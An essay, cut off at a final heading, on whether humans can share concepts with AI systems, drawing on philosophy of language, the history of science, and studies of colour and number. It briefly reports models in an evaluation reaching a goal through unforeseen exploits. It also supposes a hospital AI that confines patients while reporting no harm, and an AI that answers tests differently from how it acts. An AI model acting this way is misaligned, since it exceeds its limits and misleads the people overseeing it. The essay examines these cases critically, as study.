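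Nagel begins with people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They can't understand certain things that other adults can, but those things are still true. He then argues that there could be beings whose minds exceed ours by as much as ours exceed those people's, and that such beings might understand things we never could.

The analogy challenges Davidson's argument. An adult with a mental age of nine could follow the argument, if it were put simply enough, and wrongly conclude that every truth can be stated in the language of nine-year-olds. People in this position could still tell that others understood more, because they share a good deal of language with other adults and can see that the bridges these adults design stay up.

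Edward thinks Nagel has not made his case. The analogy explains why people find it natural to believe in inconceivable facts, but Davidson departed from that natural view because of his argument from Tarski, which Nagel never discusses. Edward compares this to answering a determinist by explaining why people find it natural to believe in free will. The criticism is fair, though anyone unconvinced by the argument from Tarski will think Nagel had less to answer.

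Edward's own example is more useful. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they show how on the board. The child knows every word of the explanation but can't follow it. In Edward's later note, *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, the child can follow a forced mate in two moves but not one in four, because the longer explanation is too much to take in. So a person may be unable to understand a truth even though it can be expressed in their language.

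Davidson can therefore agree with Nagel that superior beings might know truths we could never grasp, and add that someone could still translate those truths into English. Nagel had called Davidson an idealist, meaning that he made the world depend on minds, and Edward uses the example to reject the charge. Edward's separate paper *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?* argues that the label wouldn't fit even if Davidson did think people could conceive of everything that exists, because mountains could outlast every mind and still be the kind of thing that minds can conceive of.

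The reply preserves Davidson's thesis but makes it much less reassuring. If the reply is correct, an English version of the system's reasoning about the dam must exist, but the engineers might understand it no better than the child understands the mate in four. Knowing that English can express the reasoning would help them only if they also had some guarantee that people could understand it.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

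Deutsch offers a guarantee of this second kind in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He compares human minds to computers, which have a property most other machines lack, and his argument does not rely on translation.

In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could do the work of any other computing machine, given a description of that machine and enough memory. Modern computers are universal in this sense, so a cheap phone with enough storage can run any program that a supercomputer can, only more slowly. Some machines are too simple to be universal. One that can only add, for example, will never play chess at any speed. But the threshold is fairly low, and computers above it differ in speed and memory, not in what they can compute.

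Deutsch believes that people crossed a similar threshold when they became able to invent explanations, criticise them and replace them with better ones. This ability can be applied to any subject. For example, people whose ancestors evolved to find food on the savannah have explained how stars shine. If an alien or an AI system thought faster or remembered more, people could make up the difference with notes and computers, and eventually with additions to their own brains. He argues that claiming some further gap would remain means claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

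This last step needs more argument. A fact could have a good natural explanation that some minds can grasp and others can't. Deutsch can rule this out only if he has already shown that human minds are universal.

The comparison with computers gives that premise some support. Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk who calculates by fixed rules. If an AI system's thinking is a computation, then a person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of it by hand, so no single step need be beyond people.

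However, a person can carry out the steps without understanding them. In 1952 Turing played a game of chess by following a program on paper, taking about half an hour over each move. He understood the program because he had helped to write it, but someone who had never heard of chess could have followed the same instructions and made the same moves without knowing that they were playing a game. A typical large language model needs at least one multiplication for nearly every weight to produce one word, so a clerk who worked through a hundred billion weights by hand, at one a second, would need more than 3,000 years. The clerk would still not know why the model produced that word.

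John Searle made a famous version of this point in 1980. He imagined a man who understands no Chinese but sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and papers does understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man still doesn't, and the question here is whether people themselves would understand the machine, rather than some larger system that includes them.

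Understanding a process requires more than reproducing it. An engineer who understands why the system condemned a dam can say which readings mattered and what would have changed the verdict. The clerk could answer such questions only by rerunning the whole calculation with different numbers, as could anyone who owned the machine. Deutsch needn't disagree, since he claims that people are universal because they create explanations, and he doesn't equate explaining with simulating. But then the universality of computers can't establish that human understanding is universal. He has to rely mainly on the record of science, which is impressive but contains only the explanations people have managed to find.

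Deutsch and Nagel may not disagree. Suppose a person could understand a machine's theory only after surgeons had multiplied her memory ten-thousandfold. Deutsch would count this as a human success, because she had lacked only memory. But Edward points out that, as Nagel uses the word, a person whose faculties had improved so dramatically would no longer be one of "us". Both men could then be right, and people with ordinary brains would still not understand the theory.

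### What the view predicts about AI

If translating a thought strictly means restating it in words a language already has, the view that any thought can be translated is false. Quine gives the example of translating "Neutrinos lack mass" (since found to be false) into the language of his imagined people. A translator would have to invent words or stretch old ones, and would protest that the speakers don't know enough physics. Someone would have to teach them the physics first. Thomas Kuhn, whose account of scientific revolutions was one of Davidson's targets, later emphasized the difference between learning a language and translating it. The defensible version of the view is that people can come to understand any thought after enough teaching and with the right words added to their language.

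If this version is right, gaps in understanding between people and AI systems should shrink as people spend more time on them, build better tools and coin new terms. People who study a machine concept should get steadily better at predicting how the machine will apply it to new cases, even if they can't at first say what they have learned. The remaining failures should mostly involve arguments that are very long or change very fast. An idea that is short in the machine's terms might take years to teach, as quantum mechanics does, but people should eventually be able to learn it.

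If a small AI system learned a concept from a larger one after a few hundred examples, while human specialists with every available aid did no better than chance after years of practice, that would count heavily against the view. But its defenders could always answer that the specialists needed more time. This makes the view very hard to refute unless its defenders say in advance how much time and help they expect people to need to bridge a given gap.

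They would also have to say how quickly new gaps appear. If AI systems in some field developed ten important concepts a year and human specialists could master only three, the specialists would be 70 concepts behind after a decade, even if the view is right that each concept can be learned.

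## The view that shared words can hide different meanings

The specialists in that example would at least know which concepts they still had to learn. Other writers worry about differences in meaning that nobody notices, as with the word "unsafe" in the dam report. Fluent English would then be poor evidence that the system understood an instruction as the person giving it did.

### Wittgenstein's lion

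Writers on this subject often quote Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953): "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." On the usual reading, we would fail to understand the lion even if we knew its vocabulary and grammar, because we do not share its way of life. Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from what people do with them, such as giving orders, making jokes or comforting someone. He called these activities language games, and the shared habits and reactions behind them a form of life. Suppose the lion takes another lion's kill and says "sorry". People who hear an apology expect regret, and perhaps an offer to make up for the loss. If lions have no practice of making amends, the lion's "sorry" means something different, and human listeners will misjudge what the lion does next.

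Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies the remark to language models. He relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between matching a pattern and following a rule. A machine may print the right sum every time, but on this view it follows the rule of addition only if it belongs to a community whose members correct one another and justify their answers. Fenoglio argues that language models don't belong to one, so conversation with them is asymmetric. Only people decide whether an answer is correct and are accountable for acting on it. The answer also has no standing until someone responds to it, even if only to reject it. Fenoglio thinks this would still be true of more capable models, though easier to forget.

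Strictly, he describes a missing commitment rather than a different meaning. When an engineer writes that a dam is safe, she stakes her reputation on the claim, and her colleagues can demand her reasons. A model can produce the same sentence without anyone vouching for it. A reader who overlooks this has misunderstood the exchange, even if the sentence is clear.

But Fenoglio's argument doesn't establish whether the model will apply "safe" to the same dams as the engineers do. He says that no behavioural evidence could show that a system has joined a human practice, because joining depends on its position among people who can hold it to account. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position. A model could therefore fail his test and still classify every dam correctly. He also discusses a July 2026 incident in which models in an OpenAI evaluation reached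 their goal through a chain of exploits that nobody had foreseen. He considers this a failure of human design, because he thinks responsibility can't pass to a machine. Even if he is right about responsibility, the people who set the models' limits needed to know how the models would act on those limits.

### Alien content and alien metasemantics

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) describes two ways an AI system's meanings could differ from ours. A system has alien content if its outputs mean something that our language cannot express. It has alien metasemantics if its outputs get their meaning from different facts than human words do.

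In a thought experiment about alien content, people in a community have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports, social media posts and traffic records. The system identifies a crucial factor and finds it in several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure, among other places. The factor might be an unknown disease, which would only need a name, or it might fit none of our categories, so that people could hardly say what sort of thing they were looking for. They would still know that the system was separating things that have the factor from things that don't, and they might learn the category from examples.

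Even that much could be missing. In another of their cases, an AI system that makes maps is free to improve its methods. It gradually adopts an unfamiliar geometry and mixes distances with dates and political relations, until people can no longer recognise its output as a map.

Cappelen and Dever describe a case in which a difference in meaning could go unnoticed. A credit system prints "Lucie is high risk", and the reader takes this to mean that Lucie may well not repay a loan. But the system could be using the English words to express something different, or it might not be making a claim that could be true or false at all. A follower of Davidson would reply that a patient interpreter could find out what the system means. Cappelen and Dever answer that Davidson's method works by crediting the speaker with beliefs and desires, and that an AI system may have neither.

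Metasemantics is the study of what gives words their meanings. On one well-known theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers connects today's users of the name to the man. On other theories, meaning depends on what speakers intend. If GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had no intentions, something else would have to give its sentences their meaning. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this might be Common Crawl, an archive of web pages on which OpenAI trained the model. The meaning of GPT-3's sentence "snow is white" might then depend on how the archive extracts and stores text. The sentence could still have its ordinary meaning, because words can get the same meaning in different ways.

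Cappelen and Dever recognise that without some standard, almost anything could count as a source of meaning. In their example, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, and Alex replies that rocks mean things through the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever respond that a society without money could have a recession if barter slowed down, but not merely because everyone needed a haircut, since that has nothing to do with economic growth. Likewise, a proposed source of meaning must be able to do what meaning does, such as determine when a sentence is true. Their own suggestion about Common Crawl is incomplete by this standard, because they don't explain how a method of storing web pages could do that. They show that alien metasemantics is possible, but not that any existing system has it.

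These possibilities matter most when people give instructions. Cappelen and Dever use a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids an AI system to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The law can't guide a system that lacks the concepts of injury and harm. A system with a slightly different concept could be more dangerous, because it would appear to obey. Suppose a hospital system has learned "harm" from records of physical injuries. It might keep elderly patients in bed so that they never fall, and report that nobody had come to harm, which would be true in its own sense of the word.

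Cappelen and Dever don't conclude that people should give up on the law. People could look for a concept in the system that plays a similar role to "harm", and check whether facts about human flourishing determine how the system applies it. They could also try to adopt the system's own concepts, though this is easy to do badly. Suppose engineers define "gloobish" as whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes. They could use the word fluently for years and still know nothing about gloobish things except that the light flashes for them.

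### If ants gave the orders

An instruction can also fail even when both sides agree about every case they have discussed. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, assumes that a superintelligence would follow our instructions and asks whether we could give it sensible ones. It would probably have options that people could never think of and so couldn't list. Conitzer therefore imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes short memoirs from the humans' point of view. The humans are aligned if they do what the ants want "by the ants' own concepts", rather than what humans think is good for ants.

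In one memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater that threatens a colony. So they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies to spear them, and some ants get eaten. The ants would think this worse than having no humans at all, but they couldn't have forbidden it, because they have no concept of a farm. No one could explain to them afterwards what had gone wrong, either. A wish can therefore lead to disaster in a situation the wishers can't imagine, even if it fits every situation they can.

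A rule limiting the humans to actions that ants can recognise would prevent anteater farms, but it could also stop the humans from helping the ants. In another memoir, the humans work under this rule when a fungus begins to kill the colonies. They lead infected ants away, which any ant could recognise, but they may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

The humans in the last memoir have more freedom. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. After some controversy, it decides that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that understood relativity would have to be very different from actual ants. If the Council instead maximised the ants'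 pleasure, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them, and the ants would have lost control of their future even though the Council sincerely wanted to serve them.

Comparing people to ants may be too pessimistic. Ants can't ask questions, but people could ask a superintelligence how it planned to protect them and perhaps recognise that the plan was bad. People also approve drugs without understanding the chemistry, by testing whether patients recover. Conitzer considers whether language, culture and help from AI would let people understand enough to take part in decisions. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this, and he cites quantum mechanics as a sign that people might not understand enough. He also suspects that many alignment researchers have more modest systems in mind, to which his argument would not fully apply.

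### Concepts, language and values

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. They describe a young child who watches an adult pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child believes the tall glass holds more. The child and the adult may both want to divide the juice fairly, but they will disagree about whether the division is fair, because the child doesn't yet have the adult's concept of volume.

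Their examples from AI include a program that learned to apply the word "wolf" to snow, because the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. They also mention a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. In their view, the car did not understand that people could cross there. These cases show that a machine can use a human label for a different category. They are weaker evidence about today's language models, since neither system learned its categories from human conversation. The researchers who reported the wolf case had also chosen the photographs to make the program err this way.

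The claim that concepts must come first is also too strong if it means that people must share all the relevant concepts. The child and the adult could agree to divide biscuits fairly because both can count them. They need a shared concept of volume only when they divide juice. For an AI system, the concepts that matter are the ones that a particular instruction depends on.

In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) argues that without linguistic communication, values cannot be aligned as closely as people would need when the stakes are high. He begins with the principal–agent problem from economics, which can arise whenever one party acts on behalf of another. For example, a mechanic might replace parts that still work, and the car's owner wouldn't know enough to object. If the owner knew everything the mechanic knew, the two could agree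 on a contract that paid only for necessary repairs, and their different aims would do no harm.

Shared aims don't guarantee success. Suppose one player chooses a number, a second has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. They want the same thing, but they will probably fail unless the first can tell the second the number. LaCroix concludes that the problem comes from missing information rather than conflicting values. The same problem arises when an AI system acts for people, and the more complex people's values are, the better their means of passing information to the system has to be.

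He thinks language is uniquely good at this because it is compositional, which means that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and how they are combined. A speaker with a limited vocabulary can therefore express an unlimited number of wishes. People and machines would need a compositional language, but it would not have to be English or have every other feature of human language.

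The argument about contracts comes from an economic model, and LaCroix acknowledges that it may not hold in the real world. It assumes that both parties read the contract the same way and that somebody can enforce it, and neither is certain with a superintelligence. LaCroix also claims only that language is necessary. Language models already combine words into new sentences, so they seem to have the compositionality he asks for, but they might still attach different meanings to the words than humans do. Those differences would then carry over into the phrases built from the words, so a system with the wrong concept of harm would also misunderstand "the least harmful treatment" and "stop if anyone might come to harm".

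### Whether human text and correction are enough

Unlike Wittgenstein's lion, language models learn English from a vast amount of text in which people define words, correct each other's usage and argue about whether something counts as a promise. Developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Children also learn words from a limited number of examples and corrections, and adults never inspect the concepts that result. So a model may have had enough contact with human practice for its words to mean roughly what ours do.

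Cappelen and Dever accept part of this reply. They are fairly optimistic even about understanding the lion, whose life resembles ours in many relevant ways. An AI system is less like us in some respects, since it probably has no appetites or fears. But people built AI systems to make distinctions that matter to us, such as the one between malignant and benign tumours. Cappelen and Dever therefore call these systems "fundamentally different, but not alien".

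Fenoglio objects that a model learns from ratings which answers people preferred, but not why. Rane and colleagues say, more cautiously, that ratings act on a system's behaviour and that nobody knows exactly how they affect its concepts. Neither objection matters much where human examples and corrections are plentiful. If a model calls the same bridges safe as engineers do, in all the usual circumstances, engineers can give it instructions about bridges. But raters can't correct its use of "safe" for a design that none of them understands. The reply is therefore convincing for everyday words in everyday use, but weakest for the work that people would most want a superintelligence to do.

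### Finding a hidden difference

As with "unsafe", investigators would need cases where only one of the two meanings applies. To find such cases, they would first have to write down another meaning that the system might have learned. For the wolf program, they could use photographs of wolves on grass and huskies in snow. If the program calls the huskies wolves and misses the real wolves, it has learned to recognise snow. If its mistakes follow no pattern, it may simply be bad at recognising wolves.

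People also differ in what they mean by a word, so researchers should first measure how much. Rane and colleagues propose using studies of human concepts to set the standard for machines. When people hear "apple", some think of a sweet red one and others of a sour green one, but they rarely misunderstand each other. A machine that differed from people no more than this would share the concept well enough for most purposes.

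The hospital system could define "harm" correctly and still confine its patients, so the investigators would have to see which care plans it chose. They could also correct it once, by explaining that confinement is a harm, and see how it handled a case they hadn't mentioned, such as heavy sedation. If it began to avoid sedating patients merely to keep them still, that would be evidence of real agreement. But if it let patients out of bed and sedated them instead, it would have learned an exception and kept its old concept. A system that recognised the test might give the expected answers, so the investigators would also need to compare its answers with its conduct in ordinary use.

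Such tests could give people good reason to trust an instruction in situations they had thought of and could judge. But the ants could have tested their humans on every danger they knew and found complete agreement, because no ant would have thought to ask about an anteater farm.

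## The view that people and AI can cooperate with a partial common language

Even if people and AI systems never mean quite the same things by their words, they might still work together, as Been Kim expects. Most of the evidence for this view comes from human history, in which scientists, traders and officials have often cooperated with people whose language or theories they only partly understood.

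### One word in two theories

Physicists have used the word "mass" in different senses. In Isaac Newton's mechanics, a body has the same mass however fast it moves. Physicists of Albert Einstein's time usually said that in his theory of relativity, mass grows with speed. An electron moving at 60% of the speed of light has 1.25 times the mass it has at rest. At everyday speeds the increase is tiny, less than one part in a trillion for an airliner in flight. A follower of Newton and a follower of Einstein would therefore report the same mass for the airliner, though they would disagree about what sort of quantity they had measured.

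In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend called theories like these incommensurable. The term comes from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Philosophers disagree about how different theories must be to count as incommensurable. *Incommensurability* (Shapere 1998) takes Kuhn and Feyerabend to mean that the two concepts of mass are too different to compare at all. *Incommensurability* (Sankey 2006) uses a weaker definition that also covers theories people can compare to a limited extent.

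Eighteenth-century chemistry illustrates Kuhn's later distinction between translating a language and learning it. Chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and they wrote about "dephlogisticated air". No single modern term can replace this phrase everywhere, because it sometimes refers to oxygen and sometimes only to air with extra oxygen. But a historian can learn how these chemists used their whole set of terms, follow their arguments and teach them to students. Kuhn could therefore answer critics such as Davidson that a person can understand a theory without being able to translate it.

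Peter Galison, a historian of physics, thinks that physicists compared their concepts of mass more successfully than Kuhn allowed. *Trading Zone* describes a dispute about the electron in the early twentieth century. Max Abraham thought the electron was a rigid sphere, and Hendrik Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved. Both believed that its mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Einstein ignored the electron's structure and began with how clocks and rulers measure time and space. Experimenters bent the paths of very fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields to measure how their mass changed with speed. Kuhn had said that people could measure the old and new masses in the same way only at low speeds, but all these theorists agreed that the experiments tested their theories. When early results went against Lorentz, he wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin", meaning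 that he did not know what to do next. Einstein doubted that the experimenter had done the work properly, but he still calculated what his own theory predicted for it.

These experiments also show the limits of such agreement. Lorentz and Einstein had derived the same formula for how the electron's mass should change, so no measurement of this kind could decide between their theories. They could agree on what every photographic plate showed and still mean different things by "mass".

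### The radar laboratory

Galison uses the term "trading zone" for a setting in which groups cooperate despite such differences. He takes the idea from anthropology, and one of his examples comes from a valley in Colombia. Landowners there treated money as something neutral that grows when invested. Some peasants believed that a godparent could hide a banknote during a christening so that the priest baptised the note instead of the child. They believed the note would then return to its owner after he spent it, bringing other notes with it. A peasant could still buy eggs in a landowner's shop without confusion about the price.

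Galison's main scientific example is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which began developing radar in late 1940. Physicists and electrical engineers worked at neighbouring desks there, and one of the engineers had recorded sound for the film company MGM. Galison writes in *What can particle physicists count on?* (1999) that the two groups could barely communicate at first.

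When physicists talked about microwaves in a metal pipe, they meant an electromagnetic field with a strength and direction at every point. To describe it, they had to solve Maxwell's equations for the exact shape of the pipe. Engineers thought in terms of components, each with a voltage across it and a current through it, and knew simple rules for combining them. Neither approach worked for radar. The equations were too complicated for most real equipment, and the engineers' rules failed because microwaves are about as long as ordinary electrical components, so their energy leaked away. "Voltage" also had no obvious meaning inside a hollow pipe.

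The theorist Julian Schwinger found a solution in a technique that engineers already used. To calculate how a loudspeaker would affect a circuit, they treated the loudspeaker as a few imaginary electrical parts that had the same effect. Schwinger and his colleagues did this for the pipes and cavities of a radar set. They used Maxwell's equations to calculate what came out of a junction between pipes, and summarised the result as an "equivalent circuit". An engineer could then combine it with other parts by ordinary algebra, without knowing what the field looked like inside the junction. According to Galison, the physicists provided most of the vocabulary of this shared language and the engineers provided its grammar.

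Galison denies that this was translation, because many of the new terms described things that neither group had calculated or built before. By the end of the war, the laboratory employed 3,900 people and its mixed language had grown into a field of its own, microwave physics. Schwinger learned from this work to separate what an experiment can measure from the details it can't, and he used the same approach in his later theoretical work on how light and electrons interact.

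The laboratory's conditions favoured cooperation, though. Its staff all worked in English and shared a good deal of mathematics, and anyone could see whether a radar set had detected an aeroplane. The laboratory is good evidence that experts can cooperate despite a serious difference in concepts when they have a common task and a clear test of success, but that difference was small compared with the one people might face with a superintelligence.

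### How pidgins grow into full languages

Galison compares the engineers' and physicists' jargon to a pidgin, a simplified contact language that is nobody's native tongue. Pidgins typically arise when groups need to trade. Speakers use a small vocabulary, drop most word endings and subordinate clauses, and avoid sounds that the others find hard. At first, each speaker's way of simplifying depends on their own language. The pidgin becomes more regular as speakers of several languages start using it with one another. One conjecture is that it lasts longer if at least three languages are involved, because no single one can easily absorb it.

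As people discuss more subjects in a pidgin, it gains words and grammar. Eventually children may grow up speaking it. Linguists then call it a creole, and its speakers can use it for anything, including poetry and discussion of the language itself. So a partial language can become a full one, but only if its speakers need it for more and more of their lives.

James Bjorken and Sidney Drell's 1960s textbook on quantum field theory shows how experts can simplify a technical language for outsiders. Its first volume gives experimenters rules for calculating, for example, how a photon bounces off an electron, and its second gives theorists the proofs behind those rules. In the first volume, the symbol ψ stands for the wave function of a single particle. In the second, it stands for something that can create and destroy particles at any point in space, but the two groups still agree about how the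 photon will bounce.

A superintelligence might similarly write rules for people and keep the proofs for itself. People could do a great deal with the rules alone, but if they doubted one, they might have no one except another AI system to ask. By contrast, an experimenter who doubted one of Bjorken and Drell's rules could ask a theorist to check the proof in the second volume.

### Specimens, maps and trappers

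People with different aims can also cooperate through objects. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Annie Alexander founded the museum in 1908 because she wanted a record of California's disappearing wildlife. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence that changes in the environment drive evolution. Amateur collectors wanted to enjoy the wilderness and help protect it, the university wanted prestige, and trappers wanted money.

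Grinnell gave the collectors exact instructions for preserving an animal and recording where and when they caught it and what its habitat was like. He didn't try to teach everyone his theory, and anyone could follow the instructions without knowing evolutionary biology. The records mattered as much as the animals, and a zoologist told Star and Griesemer that without a label "a specimen is just dead meat".

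Star and Griesemer call the labelled specimens boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. They distinguish four kinds:

- a repository, such as the museum's collection, from which each group can take what it needs;
- an ideal type, such as the idea of a species, which is vague enough to apply in many places;
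- a shared outline with different contents, such as the map of California, on which collectors marked trails and campsites and biologists marked ecological zones;
- a standardised form, such as the one collectors filled in when they caught an animal.

These objects worked less well when people had to understand an instruction's purpose to follow it. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to stop trappers from killing animals with a blow to the head, which broke the skulls. The trappers saw only the commercial value of the skins, so they had no reason of their own to protect the skulls. Alexander and Grinnell could have added an instruction not to hit the head to a more detailed form, but they would still have had to foresee each way a trapper might ruin a specimen.

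### Colours and numbers without words

The radar engineers and the trappers already shared many concepts with the people they dealt with. Studies of colour and number words give some idea of how much human concepts overlap when languages differ far more widely.

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that all languages draw on a common stock of colour categories and acquire words for them in a partly fixed order. Critics objected that most of the data came from industrial societies. Kay and Maffi recount in *Red and Yellow* that missionary linguists and researchers at Berkeley began to collect data for the World Color Survey in the late 1970s. According to Kay and Cook, in *World Color Survey*, an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages named the colours of 330 standard chips.

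In *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, Kay and Regier (2003) tested whether the resulting categories were as arbitrary as the critics suggested. They calculated the centre of the range of colours that each word covered, and measured how close the centres in one language were to those in the others. They then made a thousand artificial data sets by randomly shifting each language's categories around the range of colours. The real categories lay closer together than those in any artificial set. The proposed order of colour words had weaker support. In *Semantic Universals in Color Terminology*, Kay (1996) reported that a partial analysis supported the broad idea but that he had to loosen the sequence.

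The survey recorded what people called colours, so it can't directly show what they can think without a word for it. But it suggests that a speaker whose language has one word for both green and blue wouldn't have to learn the English categories from scratch. The similarity may come partly from human eyes and partly from what people do with colours. Ratnasingam, Piantadosi and colleagues found in *Color naming across languages reflects color use* that speakers of all the surveyed languages communicate reds and yellows more precisely than blues and greens.

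In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) tested more directly what people can do without words for exact numbers. They worked with the Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon whose language seems to have none. In the first experiment, they showed speakers one spool of thread and added more until there were ten. Everyone called the single spool *hói*, which earlier researchers had translated as "one". With other speakers, they started with ten spools and took them away one at a time. Some of these speakers said *hói* when six were left, so the word probably means something like "few".

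In the second experiment, a researcher set out some spools and asked each person to lay out the same number of balloons. Fourteen adults took part, though only nine did the test with the cup.

| How the researcher presented the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In an even line facing the person | 54 of 56 |
| In a line with irregular gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a line pointing away from the person | 24 of 56 |
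| In a line, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one at a time into a cup | 12 of 36 |

Frank and colleagues conclude that people without number words can still understand that two quantities must match exactly, and that the words are a technology for remembering a quantity or carrying it from one place to another. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) report a related experiment in which Americans who were prevented from counting performed much like the Pirahã. Knowing number words since childhood didn't help these Americans much when they couldn't use them.

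It is less certain that the Pirahã were thinking about exact quantity at all, since someone can put a balloon opposite every spool without any idea of how many there are. In an earlier study, Peter Gordon found errors on the simplest task, possibly because his batteries rolled about on an uneven surface. In *Exact number concepts depend on language*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi report a study of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia among whom some adults can count higher than others. Participants could match quantities exactly only within the range they could count, which suggests that words do more than help people remember large numbers.

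On either interpretation, learning a new word can greatly extend what people can do. If the AI system in the dam example showed the engineers two sets of readings side by side, they might see the difference without having a name for it. To recognise the pattern at another dam a month later, they would probably need the name and some practice using it.

### What people would share with a superintelligence

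These cases all involve people, who have similar senses and needs. The Pirahã and the psychologists could look at the same spools and correct a mistake by moving a balloon. An AI system may have cameras but no hunger or tiredness, so it might not find the same distinctions natural. Unlike most traders, it could already converse fluently in the other side's language, but how much this helps depends on whether its words express similar concepts.

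Trade also requires each side to have something the other wants. Some people doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us, since we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do many jobs for us if we could explain what we wanted, and that AI systems can already talk to people. This is a good reply as long as AI systems need people to build chips and run power stations, but it would be weaker if machines could do all of that themselves. Even if we could talk to ants, they couldn't remember an agreement or adapt to a change of plan. People can do both, but they might not understand the tasks with which a superintelligence most needed help.

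People and AI would work at different paces. The physicists and engineers had almost five years to develop their shared language, and none of them could completely change their methods overnight. If an AI system completely changed its methods every week, it could keep using the old terms with people, but they would describe less and less of what it was doing.

The two sides would also differ in ability. Schwinger had to learn from the engineers because his own methods weren't enough. A superintelligence would probably learn people's language much faster than they could learn its language, so it would do most of the adapting, and people would hear only what it had simplified for them. They could still judge results that were easy to see, such as an aeroplane on a radar screen, but not a treatment whose side effects appeared after thirty years.

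Whether people could walk away depends more on their own choices. Alexander could have stopped paying for the museum, and a trapper who disliked Grinnell's rules could sell his skins elsewhere. Today a hospital can usually stop using an AI system that its doctors find confusing, but it would lose that option if it dismissed the staff who knew how to work without the system. People can therefore preserve their ability to leave, at some cost, even if the gap in capability between them and AI keeps growing.

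### When partial understanding serves the stronger side

Star and Griesemer point out that people who want to keep their allies must respect the allies' interests, "unless they use coercion". They count animals among the participants in the museum's work, including the beetles that cleaned flesh from the skeletons. The staff controlled these beetles with containers and some brute force. The beetles were useful and the staff understood their habits well enough, but the staff did not have to respect the beetles' interests.

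Contact languages can also help one group control another. Galison notes that pidgins sometimes arise because a dominant group refuses to teach outsiders its full language, either to protect its identity or because it thinks they couldn't learn it. The Motu people of what is now Papua New Guinea used a simplified form of their language for trade. Under British colonial rule, the police expanded this simplified Motu and used it to govern. The language gained speakers, many of whom learned it in jail and took it back to their villages.

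An agreement can also depend on a misunderstanding that favours one side. In 1840 British officials and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In the English text, the chiefs gave up "sovereignty". The Māori text used *kāwanatanga*, which is closer to "governorship", and promised that the chiefs would keep full authority over their lands. Most of the chiefs signed the Māori text, but Britain claimed sovereignty and had the power to enforce its claim. Similarly, people might make an agreement with a superintelligence in words that both sides seemed to understand, and discover a difference in meaning only when the system acted on its own reading. By then, they might be unable to insist on theirs.

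## Whether humans and machines form the same concepts

People would have less reason to fear this kind of misunderstanding if every capable mind that studied the world formed much the same concepts. A superintelligence might then know far more than people about rivers or cells, but it would divide them up in ways people could recognise. Researchers have argued from physics that minds would converge in this way, and have looked for signs of it inside neural networks.

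### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposes that different learners in the same world should settle on the same summaries of it. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. He argues that most details of a system don't affect anything far away from it, so the few that do are worth tracking for any learner.

Probability theory gives an exact version of the idea. Let X be the complete state of a system, let Y be something far from it in space or time, and let f(X) be a summary of X. The summary contains everything relevant to Y if

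P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Someone who knows only the summary can predict Y as well as someone who knows every detail of X. A summary is a good candidate for a shared concept if it is much shorter than X and works for many choices of Y.

A litre of helium at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, and a full description needs six numbers per atom to give its position and velocity. But to predict what a thermometer on the flask will show in an hour, a physicist needs only the total energy, the number of atoms and the volume. The temperature is proportional to the energy per atom. The other details stop mattering because every collision magnifies small errors in the measured positions and velocities. An observer with instruments ten times as precise could follow the individual atoms for less than a billionth of a second longer. A superintelligence would therefore find the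 concept of temperature almost as useful as people do.

Some small details do last, such as the one-letter change in a single gene that causes sickle-cell disease in children who inherit it from both parents. The body copies that letter into new cells for life, so the change affects many things far from any one cell, which makes it a natural abstraction in Wentworth's sense. But people had no concept of a gene for most of their history, so the hypothesis could be true even if machines had many useful concepts that people have not yet found. The hypothesis also depends on which distant things a learner tries to predict, and a machine might try to predict things that people ignore.

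### The Platonic representation hypothesis

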